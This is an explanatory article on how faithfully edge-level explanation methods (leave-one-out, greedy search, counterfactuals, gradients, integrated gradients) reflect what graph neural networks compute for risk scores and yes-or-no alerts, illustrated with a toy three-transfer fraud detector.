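# How Faithful Are Edge-Level Explanations of Graph Models and Their Alerts?

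## Graph models, alerts and edge explanations

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a bank's records, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. In a log of computer events, the nodes may be programs and files, with an edge for every read or write. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph, such as whether an account belongs to a fraud ring or whether a molecule causes mutations. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, climate modelling, and fraud and cybersecurity.

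The prediction doesn't include reasons. An investigator who gets an alert about an account with four hundred transfers will want to know which transfers triggered it, and an edge-level explanation provides a short list of them. The list may wrongly include transfers that look suspicious to a person but had no part in the model's computation, or leave out ones that did. Understanding how these errors can happen requires knowing what a GNN does with an edge.

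### Message passing

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For an account, these might be its age, country and average balance. The model then runs the graph through a few layers, each of which applies the same three steps at every node. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) calls these steps message, aggregate and update. First, the model computes a message from each neighbour, using the neighbour's current numbers and sometimes the features of the edge, such as the amount of a transfer. It then combines the messages by a rule that ignores their order, since a node's neighbours have no natural order. Finally, it computes new numbers for the node from the combined message and the old numbers. Each layer uses the same functions at every node, so one trained model works on graphs of any size.

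After one layer, an account's numbers depend on the accounts it deals with directly. A second layer adds the accounts those deal with, and each further layer extends the reach by one step, or "hop".

A GNN passes messages along an edge in one direction at a time, so it processes an undirected edge, such as a chemical bond, as two directed edges. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) calls each of these an arc. An explanation method may give the two arcs different scores, and anyone who wants one score per bond has to combine them, for example by adding them.

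### Sum, degree weighting and attention

GNN designs differ mostly in how they combine messages. In the three designs most relevant here, the combined message at a node v is a weighted sum over its incoming arcs, Σ c(u,v) · m(u,v), where m(u,v) is the message from neighbour u and c(u,v) is a coefficient that differs between designs.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the graph isomorphism network (GIN), in which every coefficient is 1. The model adds up the neighbours' numbers, adds the node's own numbers multiplied by (1 + ε), and feeds the total to a small ordinary neural network. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it loses the least information. A maximum ignores repeats, and an average keeps only the proportions of different kinds of neighbour, so an average gives the same result for an account with two identical incoming transfers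 as for an account with twenty. They proved that a GNN with a suitable sum can tell apart every pair of graphs that the classical Weisfeiler-Lehman test can tell apart, and that no GNN of this type can do better. The sum's drawback is that the total weight in the aggregation can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) points out.

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each message by the degrees of the two nodes. The coefficient is 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because the model also links each node to itself. The weight of one edge therefore depends on which other edges exist. For example, if an account has three counterparties with no other links, its d is 4 and theirs is 2, so each counterparty's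 message has weight 1/√8, about 0.35. Removing one counterparty raises the weight of the other two messages to 1/√6, about 0.41.

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) describes the graph attention network (GAT), which learns the weights it gives to neighbours. A small function scores each neighbour from the features at both ends of the edge, and a softmax (which raises e to each score and divides by the total) makes the weights at a node add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the third neighbour would change the first two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, so here too the edges are not independent.

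Veličković and colleagues suggested that studying attention weights might help people interpret a model. Ying and colleagues objected that an edge has the same attention value for every node's prediction, although it may be essential to one prediction and irrelevant to another. Each edge also has a separate weight in every layer, and a weight describes only how much of a message enters a node, not how later layers use that message.

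### From score to alert

The nodes and edges within reach of a prediction form its computation graph. Ying and colleagues base their explainer on the observation that this graph fully determines the information the GNN uses for a node, so an explainer never has to search outside it. In a two-layer GIN, a transfer between accounts three and four hops away cannot have contributed. The boundary is slightly less strict in a GCN, because an edge just outside the reach of the messages still counts towards the degree of a node inside it. When the model classifies a whole graph, it pools the numbers of all the nodes, so the computation graph is the whole graph.

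A classifier produces one unbounded number per class, the logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "normal" is 0, a logit of 6 for "fraud" gives a probability of 0.998, and a logit of 4 gives 0.982. Removing an edge that lowers the fraud logit from 6 to 4 therefore cuts the logit by a third but the probability by less than 0.02. Whether that edge counts as important depends on whether one uses the logit or the probability. Di Mauro and colleagues compared edge rankings on the logit, the probability and the margin between the target class and the rest, and the choice of measure changed the outcome of a few comparisons.

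In this field, a detector is a model that gives a node, edge or graph a risk score. An alert is a yes-or-no output that shows whether the score has reached a threshold. The threshold is usually set outside the model, based on how many cases the staff can review and what a missed case costs. Research papers can often avoid choosing a threshold because a common measure of detector quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), covers all of them and, as Bahi puts it, "does not commit to a single operating point". A bank has to choose one, so its investigators need to know both why the score is as high as it is and why it reached the threshold, which can have different explanations.

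### Three transfers into one account

A very small detector shows how. An account receives up to three transfers, a, b and c, each present (1) or absent (0). Its score is

4 · min(1, a + b) + 2c

and the system raises an alert at 3 or more. With all three transfers present the score is 6. Transfers a and b are redundant, since either alone adds the full 4 points and raises the alert, and the second adds nothing. Transfer c alone brings 2 points and no alert.

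In a variant, the score is 4 · max(0, a + b − 1) + 2c, so a and b raise the score only when both are present.

| Transfers present | Score | Alert | Variant score | Variant alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| c only | 2 | no | 2 | no |
| a only, or b only | 4 | yes | 0 | no |
| a and b | 4 | yes | 4 | yes |
| c with one of a and b | 6 | yes | 2 | no |
| a, b and c | 6 | yes | 6 | yes |

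Transfer c adds 2 points whatever else is present, so a faithful explanation of the score of 6 has to include it. But adding c doesn't change a "no" to a "yes" in any row, so an explanation of the alert can leave it out.

A one-layer GIN can compute both scores exactly. The senders of a and b get the features (1, 0), the sender of c gets (0, 1) and the receiving account gets (0, 0). The sum over incoming messages is then (a + b, c). Xu and colleagues note that one-hot features like these need no processing before the sum. Three units of the form ReLU(x) = max(0, x) then compute both scores, with different output weights for each. Because min(1, x) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the first score is 4 ReLU(a + b) − 4 ReLU(a + b − 1) + 2 ReLU(c). The variant is 4 ReLU(a + b − 1) + 2 ReLU(c). A plain average over the senders cannot compute the variant, because it gives (1, 0) both for a alone and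 for a with b, where the scores have to be 0 and 4.

Using a GIN also avoids ambiguity about what it means to remove an edge. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting an edge from the graph and silencing its message give the same output in a GIN with sum aggregation.

Both patterns are plausible. *FlowX* (2022), which introduces an explainer based on message routes, states that GNNs generally use redundant information in their predictions. The variant resembles tasks that Ying and colleagues mention, where an edge matters only if another path closes a cycle with it.

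### From edge scores to a subgraph

Most explainers first produce an edge attribution, a number for each edge that estimates its contribution to one output. People rarely want to read hundreds of numbers, so a second step reduces them to an explanation subgraph, a small set of edges with their nodes. This second step gets little attention, although it can determine what the investigator sees.

A threshold keeps every edge that scores above a cut-off, so the number of edges varies from case to case. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring edges, so with k = 5 it returns five edges even when only one influenced the prediction. A third rule keeps a fixed share of the graph. For malware detection, *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) describes ranking edges by weight and keeping the highest until the subgraph reaches a set size relative to the original. *PowerGraph*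 (2024), a benchmark on power grids, takes its options from the evaluation framework GraphFramEx, which offers a sparsity level, a threshold and top-k because there is no such thing as a good size for an explanation.

Comparing methods requires some rule for the size of an explanation. *GInX-Eval* (2023) observes that some explainers return sparse explanations while others give weight to almost every edge. The choice of rule can also make a method look better than it is. Ying and colleagues set the size limit to 10 on real data, but on their synthetic graphs they set it to the size of the pattern they had planted. This gave the explainer the size of the right answer in advance, which an investigator never has.

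Transfers a and b play identical roles, so a method that treats them alike gives them equal scores. If those scores are the highest, a top-1 rule has to break the tie by some convention. Di Mauro and colleagues break ties by the arc's position in the file, and they checked that random tie-breaking left their verdicts unchanged. For a single alert, the convention could still determine which customer's transfer appears on the screen.

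Some methods also require the edges in an explanation to be connected. This makes sense for a prediction about one node, because a message on an edge with no path to that node cannot reach it. Ying and colleagues find that their explanations tend to be connected anyway. The same reasoning does not apply when the model classifies a whole graph, because pooling combines numbers from all of the graph's nodes. They suggest that one can then keep only the largest connected piece, for example in chemistry, where the expected answer is a functional group. The result is easier to read, but the model may have used the discarded pieces.

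### Faithful and plausible

That trade-off is an instance of a distinction from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

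Asking users whether an explanation helps them does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model decides. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-made labels.

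Research on graphs still often relies on such labels. A typical benchmark plants in each graph a pattern that determines its class, then checks whether the explainer finds it. *L2XGNN* (2022) calls an explanation accurate if it finds the edges responsible for the graph's true class, and faithful if it finds the edges that cause the GNN's prediction. These are the same edges only if the GNN learned to use the planted pattern. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) therefore reports recovery of the pattern as plausibility, separately from faithfulness. On one of its two annotated datasets, the attribution method integrated gradients scored an AUROC of 0.22 when applied to a GIN, where guessing would score 0.5. The score alone doesn't show whether the method failed or correctly reported that the GIN relied on something else.

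Which quality matters depends on the explanation's purpose. A chemist who wants to learn about molecules can use an explanation that identifies the real cause, even if the model didn't rely on it. Someone who must justify or contest an alert needs to know how the model produced it, even if the model was wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the full computation loses something. They point out that every heat-map of scores assumes the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. The three-transfer detector violates this assumption because the contribution of a depends on whether b is present, so no single score for a can be right in every situation.

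### Sufficient and necessary

Researchers can't see a model's reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness by changing the graph and watching the output. An explanation is sufficient if the output stays the same when the rest of the graph is changed or removed, and necessary if the output changes when the explanation itself is changed or removed. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) takes these terms from logic and holds that a good explanation should be both. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures the degree of each and combines the two with a harmonic mean, so that a high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on the other. The widely used scores Fid− and Fid+ measure the same two properties.

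An explanation's size also has to be considered, because the whole graph is always a sufficient explanation. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, therefore scores how concentrated an explanation is as well as how faithful it is. *PowerGraph* states that explanations that are too small will not be sufficient and ones that are too big will not be necessary. The claim about big explanations holds only if "necessary" means that every part is needed, since deleting a very large explanation all at once will nearly always change the output.

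The three-transfer alert illustrates the difference. The pair {a, b} is necessary as a whole, because deleting both a and b lowers the score to 2 and stops the alert. Deleting only one of them does not stop it. In the variant, deleting a, b, or both stops the alert.

In the original detector, either transfer a or transfer b is enough to keep the alert, and stopping it requires removing both. In the variant, keeping the alert requires both transfers, and removing either one stops it. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set would therefore show an investigator of the original alert only one transfer, say a. If the investigator then established that a was harmless and removed it from the record, the alert would remain, with the score still at 6.

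## Removing one edge, or a small set, and measuring the change

An investigator can test whether a transfer mattered by deleting it from the record and rerunning the detector. Many explainers do little more than repeat this test systematically. They differ mainly in which other edges are present during the test, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

Let f(S) be the model's output when the graph contains only the edges in a set S. The output may be a risk score, a class probability or a yes-or-no alert. The marginal contribution of an edge e to S is

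f(S with e) − f(S)

In the three-transfer detector, a contributes 4 points to an empty graph and nothing to a graph that already contains b.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is an edge's marginal contribution when S holds all the other edges, so it compares the full graph with the same graph minus that edge. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) calls it occlusion and describes it as a simple baseline. It takes one model call for the full graph and one more per edge, and the calls can run in parallel. In a GCN, the result also depends on whether the deletion changes the node degrees.

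The method measures exactly how the output would differ if one edge were absent and everything else stayed the same. This is useful if, say, the bank discovers that it recorded a transfer by mistake, but less useful for explaining why the alert went off.

In the three-transfer detector, removing a or b alone leaves the score at 6, and removing c alone lowers it to 4. Leave-one-out therefore assigns 0 to a and b and 2 to c, which ranks c first. But removing c does not clear the alert, while removing a and b together does. If leave-one-out measures the change in the alert instead of the score, all three values are 0, and the alert appears to the investigator to have no cause.

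In the variant, where a and b add 4 points only as a pair, the leave-one-out values are 4, 4 and 2. They sum to 10, although the score is 6, because removing either a or b loses the same 4 points, and leave-one-out counts them twice.

Redundant edges therefore make the sum of the leave-one-out values lower than the score, and joint effects make it higher. These two errors can cancel, so a sum equal to the score does not rule out either one. For example, suppose one pair of edges adds 4 points if either edge is present, and another pair adds 4 points only if both are present. The score is 8, and the leave-one-out values are 0, 0, 4 and 4, which also sum to 8.

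A molecule with two nitro groups (each a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) is a realistic case of redundancy. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a molecule to discuss the task of detecting whether at least one nitro group is present. If a model had learned exactly this rule, removing any single bond would not change its answer, so leave-one-out would give every bond a zero.

Removing edges two at a time would expose the pair {a, b}. For 400 edges, this takes 79,800 calls instead of 400, and it still fails if three transfers are interchangeable. If a fraud ring sends twenty transfers, any one of which is enough to trigger the alert, no test shows an effect unless it removes all twenty. The general solution is to average an edge's marginal contribution over many sets S, which is the idea behind Shapley values. Another solution, which takes less computation, is to let S change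 as the explanation grows.

### Greedy addition and RC-Explainer

Greedy addition starts from an empty graph. It tries each edge, keeps the one that raises the output most, and then tries the remaining edges with that one in place. Choosing k of m edges takes km − k(k−1)/2 model calls, plus one for the empty graph.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this causal screening in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*. They score a candidate edge as log(p with the edge / p without it), where p is the probability of the predicted class given the edges chosen so far. They multiply this by the class's probability on the full graph, which is the same for every candidate. In one molecule, a single nitrogen-oxygen bond on its own gave a predicted probability of 72% that the molecule causes mutations, and adding a second such bond raised this to 95%. A gradient method ranked a nitrogen-carbon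 bond higher, but that bond alone gave 31%, and adding a carbon-carbon bond raised this by only 4 points.

In the three-transfer detector, a and b would each add 4 points at the first step, and c would add 2. The method breaks the tie by some convention and picks a. After that, b adds nothing and c adds 2, so the order is a, c, b. The first choice, a, is sufficient for the alert but not necessary, and b comes last even though it scored the same as a at the first step. Wang and colleagues similarly report that in their experiments, once the most influential edges are in, their explainer picks the rest at random.

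Greedy addition does worse when edges have joint effects. In the variant, neither a nor b alone adds anything to an empty graph, so the method starts with c. Neither alone adds anything to c, so a version that stops when no edge helps returns only c, which is not enough to trigger the alert. A version that continues reaches the alert only after adding all three transfers, although a and b are enough.

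Trying every candidate edge at every step is slow on large graphs, so Wang and colleagues train a second network, RC-Explainer, to choose the sequence. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to the rewards its choices receive. At each step, the network takes the edges chosen so far as input and gives every remaining edge a probability of being next. The reward for adding an edge is its marginal contribution, plus 1 if the chosen edges now produce the original prediction and minus 1 if they don't. Because the network is trained on many graphs, it can pick edges on a new graph without testing each one in the model.

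The experiments compare RC-Explainer with CXPlain, which learns to predict the effect of removing each feature separately. When the explainers could keep 10% of a molecule's edges, the model repeated its original prediction on 98.6% of RC-Explainer's selections and 86.8% of CXPlain's. On Reddit discussion graphs, the figures were 47.2% and 27.9%. These results support the case for judging an edge together with those already chosen, though the test somewhat favours RC-Explainer because its reward includes the property that the test measures.

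Even after training, RC-Explainer took 0.68 seconds per molecule but 23.8 seconds per Reddit graph, which has about 600 edges, because it still has to score every remaining edge at each step. It also starts with no edges, so the model being explained must judge small fragments of a kind it never saw in training. On a dataset of image descriptions, accuracy dropped steeply when the explanation grew from 10% to 20% of the edges. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to disconnected, unnatural subgraphs. In one case, the method had already found "surfboard on water", which was nearly enough for the class "surfing", and then added "footprint on sand".

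### Greedy deletion and Gem

Greedy deletion starts from the full graph and repeatedly removes the edge whose removal changes the score least, as long as the model's decision stays the same. The remaining edges form a sufficient set. In the original detector, it first removes a, which doesn't change the score. Removing b would then lower the score by 4 and removing c would lower it by 2, so it removes c next. It keeps b because the alert would end without it. In the variant, it removes c first and keeps the pair {a, b}. Deletion finds this pair, which addition missed, because both transfers are present from the start.

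This method needs a new round of model calls after every deletion, so reducing 400 edges to 5 takes about 80,000 calls. In *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Lan and Li (2021) prepare training data for their explainer, Gem, with a version that needs fewer calls. They first compute how much the model's loss (its error on the correct label) rises when each edge is removed on its own. They call this leave-one-out change in loss the edge's causal contribution, after Granger's idea that x causes y if knowing x helps to predict y.

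These contributions are not independent, for example when a cycle makes the same node both a direct and an indirect neighbour. The procedure therefore sorts the edges once, from least to most important, and tries removing each in turn. It removes an edge permanently if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise keeps it and records the change in loss. Where the explanation should be connected, as in chemistry, it also keeps only the largest connected piece. The procedure takes roughly two model calls per edge. If the example account really is fraudulent, the procedure removes edge a and keeps edges b and c.

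Measuring the loss against the correct label causes a problem when the detector raises a false alert. Removing a transfer that pushed the score up then lowers the loss, so the procedure gives that transfer a negative contribution and deletes it, even though it helped cause the alert. Measuring the loss against the model's own prediction would avoid this.

Gem then trains a graph autoencoder, a network that reads a graph and outputs a weight for each edge, to reproduce the recorded contributions. Once trained, the autoencoder doesn't need to call the original model. On BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with 80 small house-shaped patterns attached, Gem took 0.5 milliseconds per node, compared with 265 milliseconds for the mask-learning method GNNExplainer.

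But the network trained to imitate the search produces considerably worse explanations. Lin and colleagues measure how often the model gives the right answer when it sees only the explanation. With 15 edges per molecule, the subgraphs from the deletion procedure reached 90.7% on a mutagenicity dataset, while those from the trained network reached 66.3% on its test molecules. With 30 edges, the figures were 95.8% and 83.4%. Part of the gap may come from the difference between training and test molecules. Still, anyone who has to explain only a few dozen alerts a day could run the search itself.

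### EiG-Search

EiG-Search needs no training and chooses the explanation's size separately for each graph. It first scores each edge by setting its weight to zero and dividing the change in output by the size of the change to the graph. Lu and colleagues call this score a linear gradient because it is the slope of a straight line between the outputs with and without the edge. In an unweighted graph, the divisor is the same for every edge, so the edges rank as they would under leave-one-out.

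The method then takes the top 2 edges, the top 3, and so on up to all but one. For each set it computes Fid+ minus Fid−, where Fid+ is the drop in output when the set is removed and Fid− is the drop when only the set is kept. It returns the set with the highest difference. This adds two model calls per set size. Lu and colleagues describe the total as linear in the number of edges, which is true of the number of calls, but each call also takes longer on a larger graph.

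The scan considers only sets of top-ranked edges. In the original detector the ranking is c, a, b, and the only size to test is 2, so EiG-Search returns {c, a}. Removing these two edges leaves b, and the alert remains. Removing {a, b} would end the alert, but the scan never considers that pair.

On four datasets, EiG-Search had the best Fid+ minus Fid− of the explainers compared. It had an advantage, since it was the only one that searched for a high value of this measure, so Lu and colleagues gave several of the other methods the same scan over sizes. All of them improved, but EiG-Search still scored higher, including against integrated gradients. On these molecules and synthetic graphs, then, plain leave-one-out ranked edges better than more elaborate scores did. On one dataset, EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per molecule, while SubgraphX, a search method based on Shapley values, took 420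 seconds.

The table compares the procedures on an account with 400 edges and shows what each returns for the two small detectors. Procedures that need an explanation size use 5.

| Procedure | Model calls for 400 edges | Original detector | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 401 | values 0, 0, 2 | values 4, 4, 2 |
| Greedy addition | about 2,000 | order a, c, b | order c, a, b |
| Greedy deletion, new scores after each step | about 80,000 | keeps b | keeps a and b |
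| Deletion in one pass, as in Gem | about 800 | keeps b and c | keeps all three |
| EiG-Search | about 1,200 | a and c | a and b |
| Testing the removal of every set of up to 5 edges | about 84 billion | a with b | a, or b |

### The smallest set that changes the decision

Unlike the others, the last row is about finding the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the decision. Researchers call the altered graph a counterfactual. This search suits alerts because it deals directly with the yes-or-no output, and nobody has to choose the explanation's size in advance.

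It is also much harder to answer. Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, point out that the number of possible altered graphs grows exponentially, and that no exact method can always be fast when the model is unknown. Any one of the 2^m sets of edges might be the only one that works.

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search through sets with gradual adjustment. The method gives every edge a number, maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and deletes the edges that fall below 0.5. If the model's prediction for the node changes and the set of deleted edges is no larger than the smallest stored so far, the method stores that set. It then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent on a loss with two parts. The first part pushes the prediction away from the original class and switches off once the class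 has changed. The second is proportional to the number of deleted edges, so after the class changes, the loss only favors restoring edges. The experiments used 500 rounds per node, which is fewer model calls than most of the procedures in the table would need for 400 edges, although each round also requires a gradient.

The tests used three synthetic graphs with planted patterns. When the method succeeded, it deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, and in at least 94% of the cases that could be checked, all the deleted edges belonged to the planted pattern. But it found no deletion that changed the prediction for 21% of nodes on one graph, 7% on another and 39% on BA-Shapes. These were failures of the search, because deleting edges at random changed the prediction of every node on all three graphs, although on BA-Shapes the smallest random deletions averaged 503 edges.

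Success also depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) reran CF-GNNExplainer and found edge deletions that changed the prediction for every BA-Shapes node, but for only 39% of nodes on the tree-and-cycle graph, compared with 79% in the original experiment.

For whole-graph classification, an exhaustive search over up to two edge deletions and two additions shows how far the faster methods are from the smallest counterfactual. On graphs of about 25 edges that contain either a five-node cycle or a house, a single edge change was always enough to change the prediction. Five published explainers needed between 4 and 37 changes on average, though one of them, CF², had a harder task because it can only delete edges, while the others can also add them. On molecules, the exhaustive search often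 ran out of time but still found a counterfactual for 65% of them, compared with 22% for CF².

Villia and colleagues also check for superfluous changes by testing how many smaller subsets of a counterfactual leave the prediction unchanged. If no change is superfluous, all of them do. CF-GNNExplainer scored only 0.07 on the citation network Cora, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its best counterfactuals contain superfluous deletions, because the score averages over all the counterfactuals found for a node, including larger ones that the method later improved on. On the tree-and-cycle graph, the score was only 0.50 even though the best counterfactuals averaged exactly one deleted edge and so had nothing superfluous to remove.

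### Explanation or attack?

A tiny change that flips a prediction can also be an attack on the model. Lucic and colleagues say that explanations differ from attacks partly in intent, and they cite the high share of their deletions that fall inside the planted patterns as evidence that these deletions are informative. But on the cycle-or-house graphs, only 60% of the single changes found by exhaustive search touched the pattern that defines the class.

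Villia and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the explanations. It does make them less plausible, since a chemist or an investigator would expect the change to involve the relevant pattern. Their faithfulness is harder to fault, because the model did change its answer, and anyone relying on the model should know if an irrelevant edge can cause that. But such a change does not show that the model used that part of the graph to reach its original answer, especially if the change was to add an edge.

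Several recent methods do add edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses techniques from adversarial attacks to find influential additions and combines them with deletions, and *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) extends the search to node features. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) deletes edges only within a subgraph that another explainer has selected, but can add edges elsewhere. For an alert, an added edge shows what further activity would have made the account look normal. That may interest a customer who wants to avoid the next alert, but an investigator can't use it to learn which of the existing transfers caused this one.

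### When no deletion works

*RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) studies graphs with several types of edge, such as shared authors and shared keywords between papers, and deletes whole types instead of single edges. When there are few types, it can test every combination, so it either finds the smallest set of types whose removal changes the prediction or shows that no such set exists. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten types took about 10 seconds.

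On their benchmarks, such a set existed in only 17% to 33% of cases. A model also uses the node's own features, which remain after every edge is removed. If a detector flags an account mostly for its age and country, no list of transfers can explain the alert, and it is better for an explainer to report this than to return the highest-scoring transfers anyway.

Yao and Zhao also found predictions that changed when they removed some of the types but not when they removed all of them. This happens because some edges can raise a score while others lower it. Removing a customer's regular salary payments may raise a fraud score, and removing the suspicious transfers as well may lower it again. So even when removing everything has no effect, removing a smaller set may still change the decision.

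### Small, smallest and unique

Because fast searches tend to delete too many edges, several methods add a second phase that puts some back. With the original detector, a search that deletes the most influential transfer first starts with c, which has the only non-zero leave-one-out value, and must then delete a and b as well to end the alert. The second phase tests whether each transfer can be restored. Restoring c gives a score of 2 and no alert, so c is put back. Restoring a or b as well would bring the alert back, so both remain deleted. The result is {a, b}, which is the correct answer.

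Abrate and Bonchi use this approach with random changes. They alter the graph until the class changes, then undo the alterations in batches, which grow while the new class holds and shrink when it doesn't. On a simple classifier, the results came very close to the known best answer. *CoDy* (2024) covers graphs whose edges are events in time, as in payment records and computer logs. Its greedy method tries removing a few past events at each step, keeps the removal that pushes the prediction furthest towards the opposite answer, and stops when the prediction changes.

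Putting edges back guarantees only that no single remaining deletion is unnecessary. Yao and Zhao restore edges in this way within the types they have identified, and they call the result irreducible, not minimal. Suppose a detector raises an alert when an account makes one large payment abroad and also receives at least one of three suspicious transfers. Deleting all three transfers ends the alert, and restoring any of them brings it back, so the set is irreducible. It is not minimal, because deleting only the payment abroad would also end the alert.

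There can be more than one smallest set. In the variant, removing either a or b alone ends the alert. Lu and colleagues show a molecule in which one explainer marks a carbon-oxygen bond as critical but leaves another with identical surroundings unmarked. They count this as a failure to recognise equivalent edges. But if the aim is to find a smallest set, and breaking either bond is enough, then marking only one of them is correct.

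There can be a great many equally good answers. Suppose an alert goes off when an account receives at least ten transfers of a certain kind, and one account has received twenty. Ending the alert means removing eleven, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them. An explainer that lists eleven transfers has found a smallest set, but an investigator reading the list would wrongly conclude that the other nine transfers were different from those eleven.

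## Gradients with respect to edges and relevance propagation

Testing edges by deletion takes hundreds of model runs for an account with 400 transfers. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, needs much less computation. It works backwards from the output and computes, in one pass, how fast the output would change with each number that went into it. An explainer can apply it to edges once each edge has a number.

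### A derivative for an edge

An edge is either present or absent, so it has no derivative as it stands. The usual solution is to multiply its message by a weight w, which is 1 for a present edge and 0 for an absent one, and to allow every value in between. The output becomes a function f of all the weights, and the edge gradient is

∂f/∂w_e, with every weight at 1

In a GCN or GAT, the result also depends on whether the weight acts before or after the model computes its degree or attention coefficients.

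Gradient times input is w_e · ∂f/∂w_e, which equals the gradient when all weights are 1. When the weights are transfer amounts in euros, the gradient gives the effect per euro, and the product scales this up to the whole transfer.

In the three-transfer detector, the score is 4 · min(1, a + b) + 2c. With all three transfers present, a + b is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so the first term is saturated and slightly reducing a doesn't change the score. The gradients for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 2. In the variant, where the score is 4 · max(0, a + b − 1) + 2c, the gradients are 4, 4 and 2.

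The sign of an edge's gradient shows the direction of its effect, so a regular salary payment that lowers the fraud score has a negative gradient. Some users rank edges by absolute value, which can put such a payment at the top of a list of supposed reasons for the alert.

Gradients can explain the score but not the alert. The alert switches from "no" to "yes" at the threshold and is constant on either side, where its gradient with respect to every edge is zero.

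### A small change and a removal

In both small detectors, the gradients equal the leave-one-out values. This happens whenever the output changes linearly as the edge's weight goes from 1 to 0 and the other edges stay unchanged.

The gradient and the effect of removal can disagree when the score has a ceiling. Suppose that only one transfer arrives and the score is 4 · min(1, 2a). At a = 1 the gradient is 0, but removing the transfer lowers the score from 4 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same kind of function to show that a plain gradient can miss an input that changed the output.

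Gradients and removal can also disagree when a model uses an edge more than once. In a two-layer model, a message can travel from an account to a counterparty and back, crossing the same edge twice. That part of the score is proportional to w², where w is the edge's weight, so its gradient at w = 1 is twice the drop caused by removing the edge. He and colleagues prove that gradients and removal agree in a linear GNN if each layer's copy of the edge has its own weight.

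They also recorded how often an edge's gradient changed sign as its weight went from 1 to 0. Few gradients changed sign when the model classified nodes, but almost all did when it classified whole graphs. So for whole graphs, a positive gradient is weak evidence that removing the edge would lower the score.

In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested plain gradients with eight models on eight node-classification datasets. For each node, they took the 10% of nearby edges with the highest gradient scores and combined the set's Fid+ and Fid− into one score. On a scale of 0 to 100, the selected edges beat random ones by an average of 31 points for the best model, but by 14 or less for five others, including a GCN and a GAT. The gradients may have picked the right edges even where the figures are low, because a model that relies mainly on a node's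 own features has few influential edges to find.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. For edges, the usual baseline is the empty graph, and the path raises all the weights together from 0 to 1:

IG_e = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂w_e (α, …, α) dα

*A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) uses this formula to find which parts of a tissue sample a model relies on to predict tumour stage.

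In the original detector, a + b equals 2α on this path. The gradient for a is 4 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, which averages to 2. Transfer b also gets 2, and so does c, whose gradient is 2 throughout. In the variant, the gradient for a is 0 in the first half and 4 in the second, so all three values are again 2.

In both cases they sum to the score of 6. This is the completeness property:

Σ IG_e = f(all edges) − f(no edges)

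It holds because the output changes along the path at a rate equal to the sum of the gradients, and adding up that rate over the path gives the total change. A real detector rarely gives an account with no transfers a score of 0, since the account's own features still affect it. The attributions then cover only the part of the score that the edges added.

Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, however many edges there are. Using too few points gives the wrong total. For example, sampling the original detector at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives a and b only 1.6 each, which makes the total 5.2. Di Mauro and colleagues use this kind of discrepancy to choose the number of points. They also show that adding the values of an edge's two arcs preserves completeness.

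### What completeness leaves open

Attributions can add up to the correct total and still give little information about single edges. Integrated gradients assigns edge a the value 2 in both detectors, but removing a has no effect in the original, while in the variant it lowers the score by 4 points and ends the alert. An investigator can't tell from the attributions which of these will happen.

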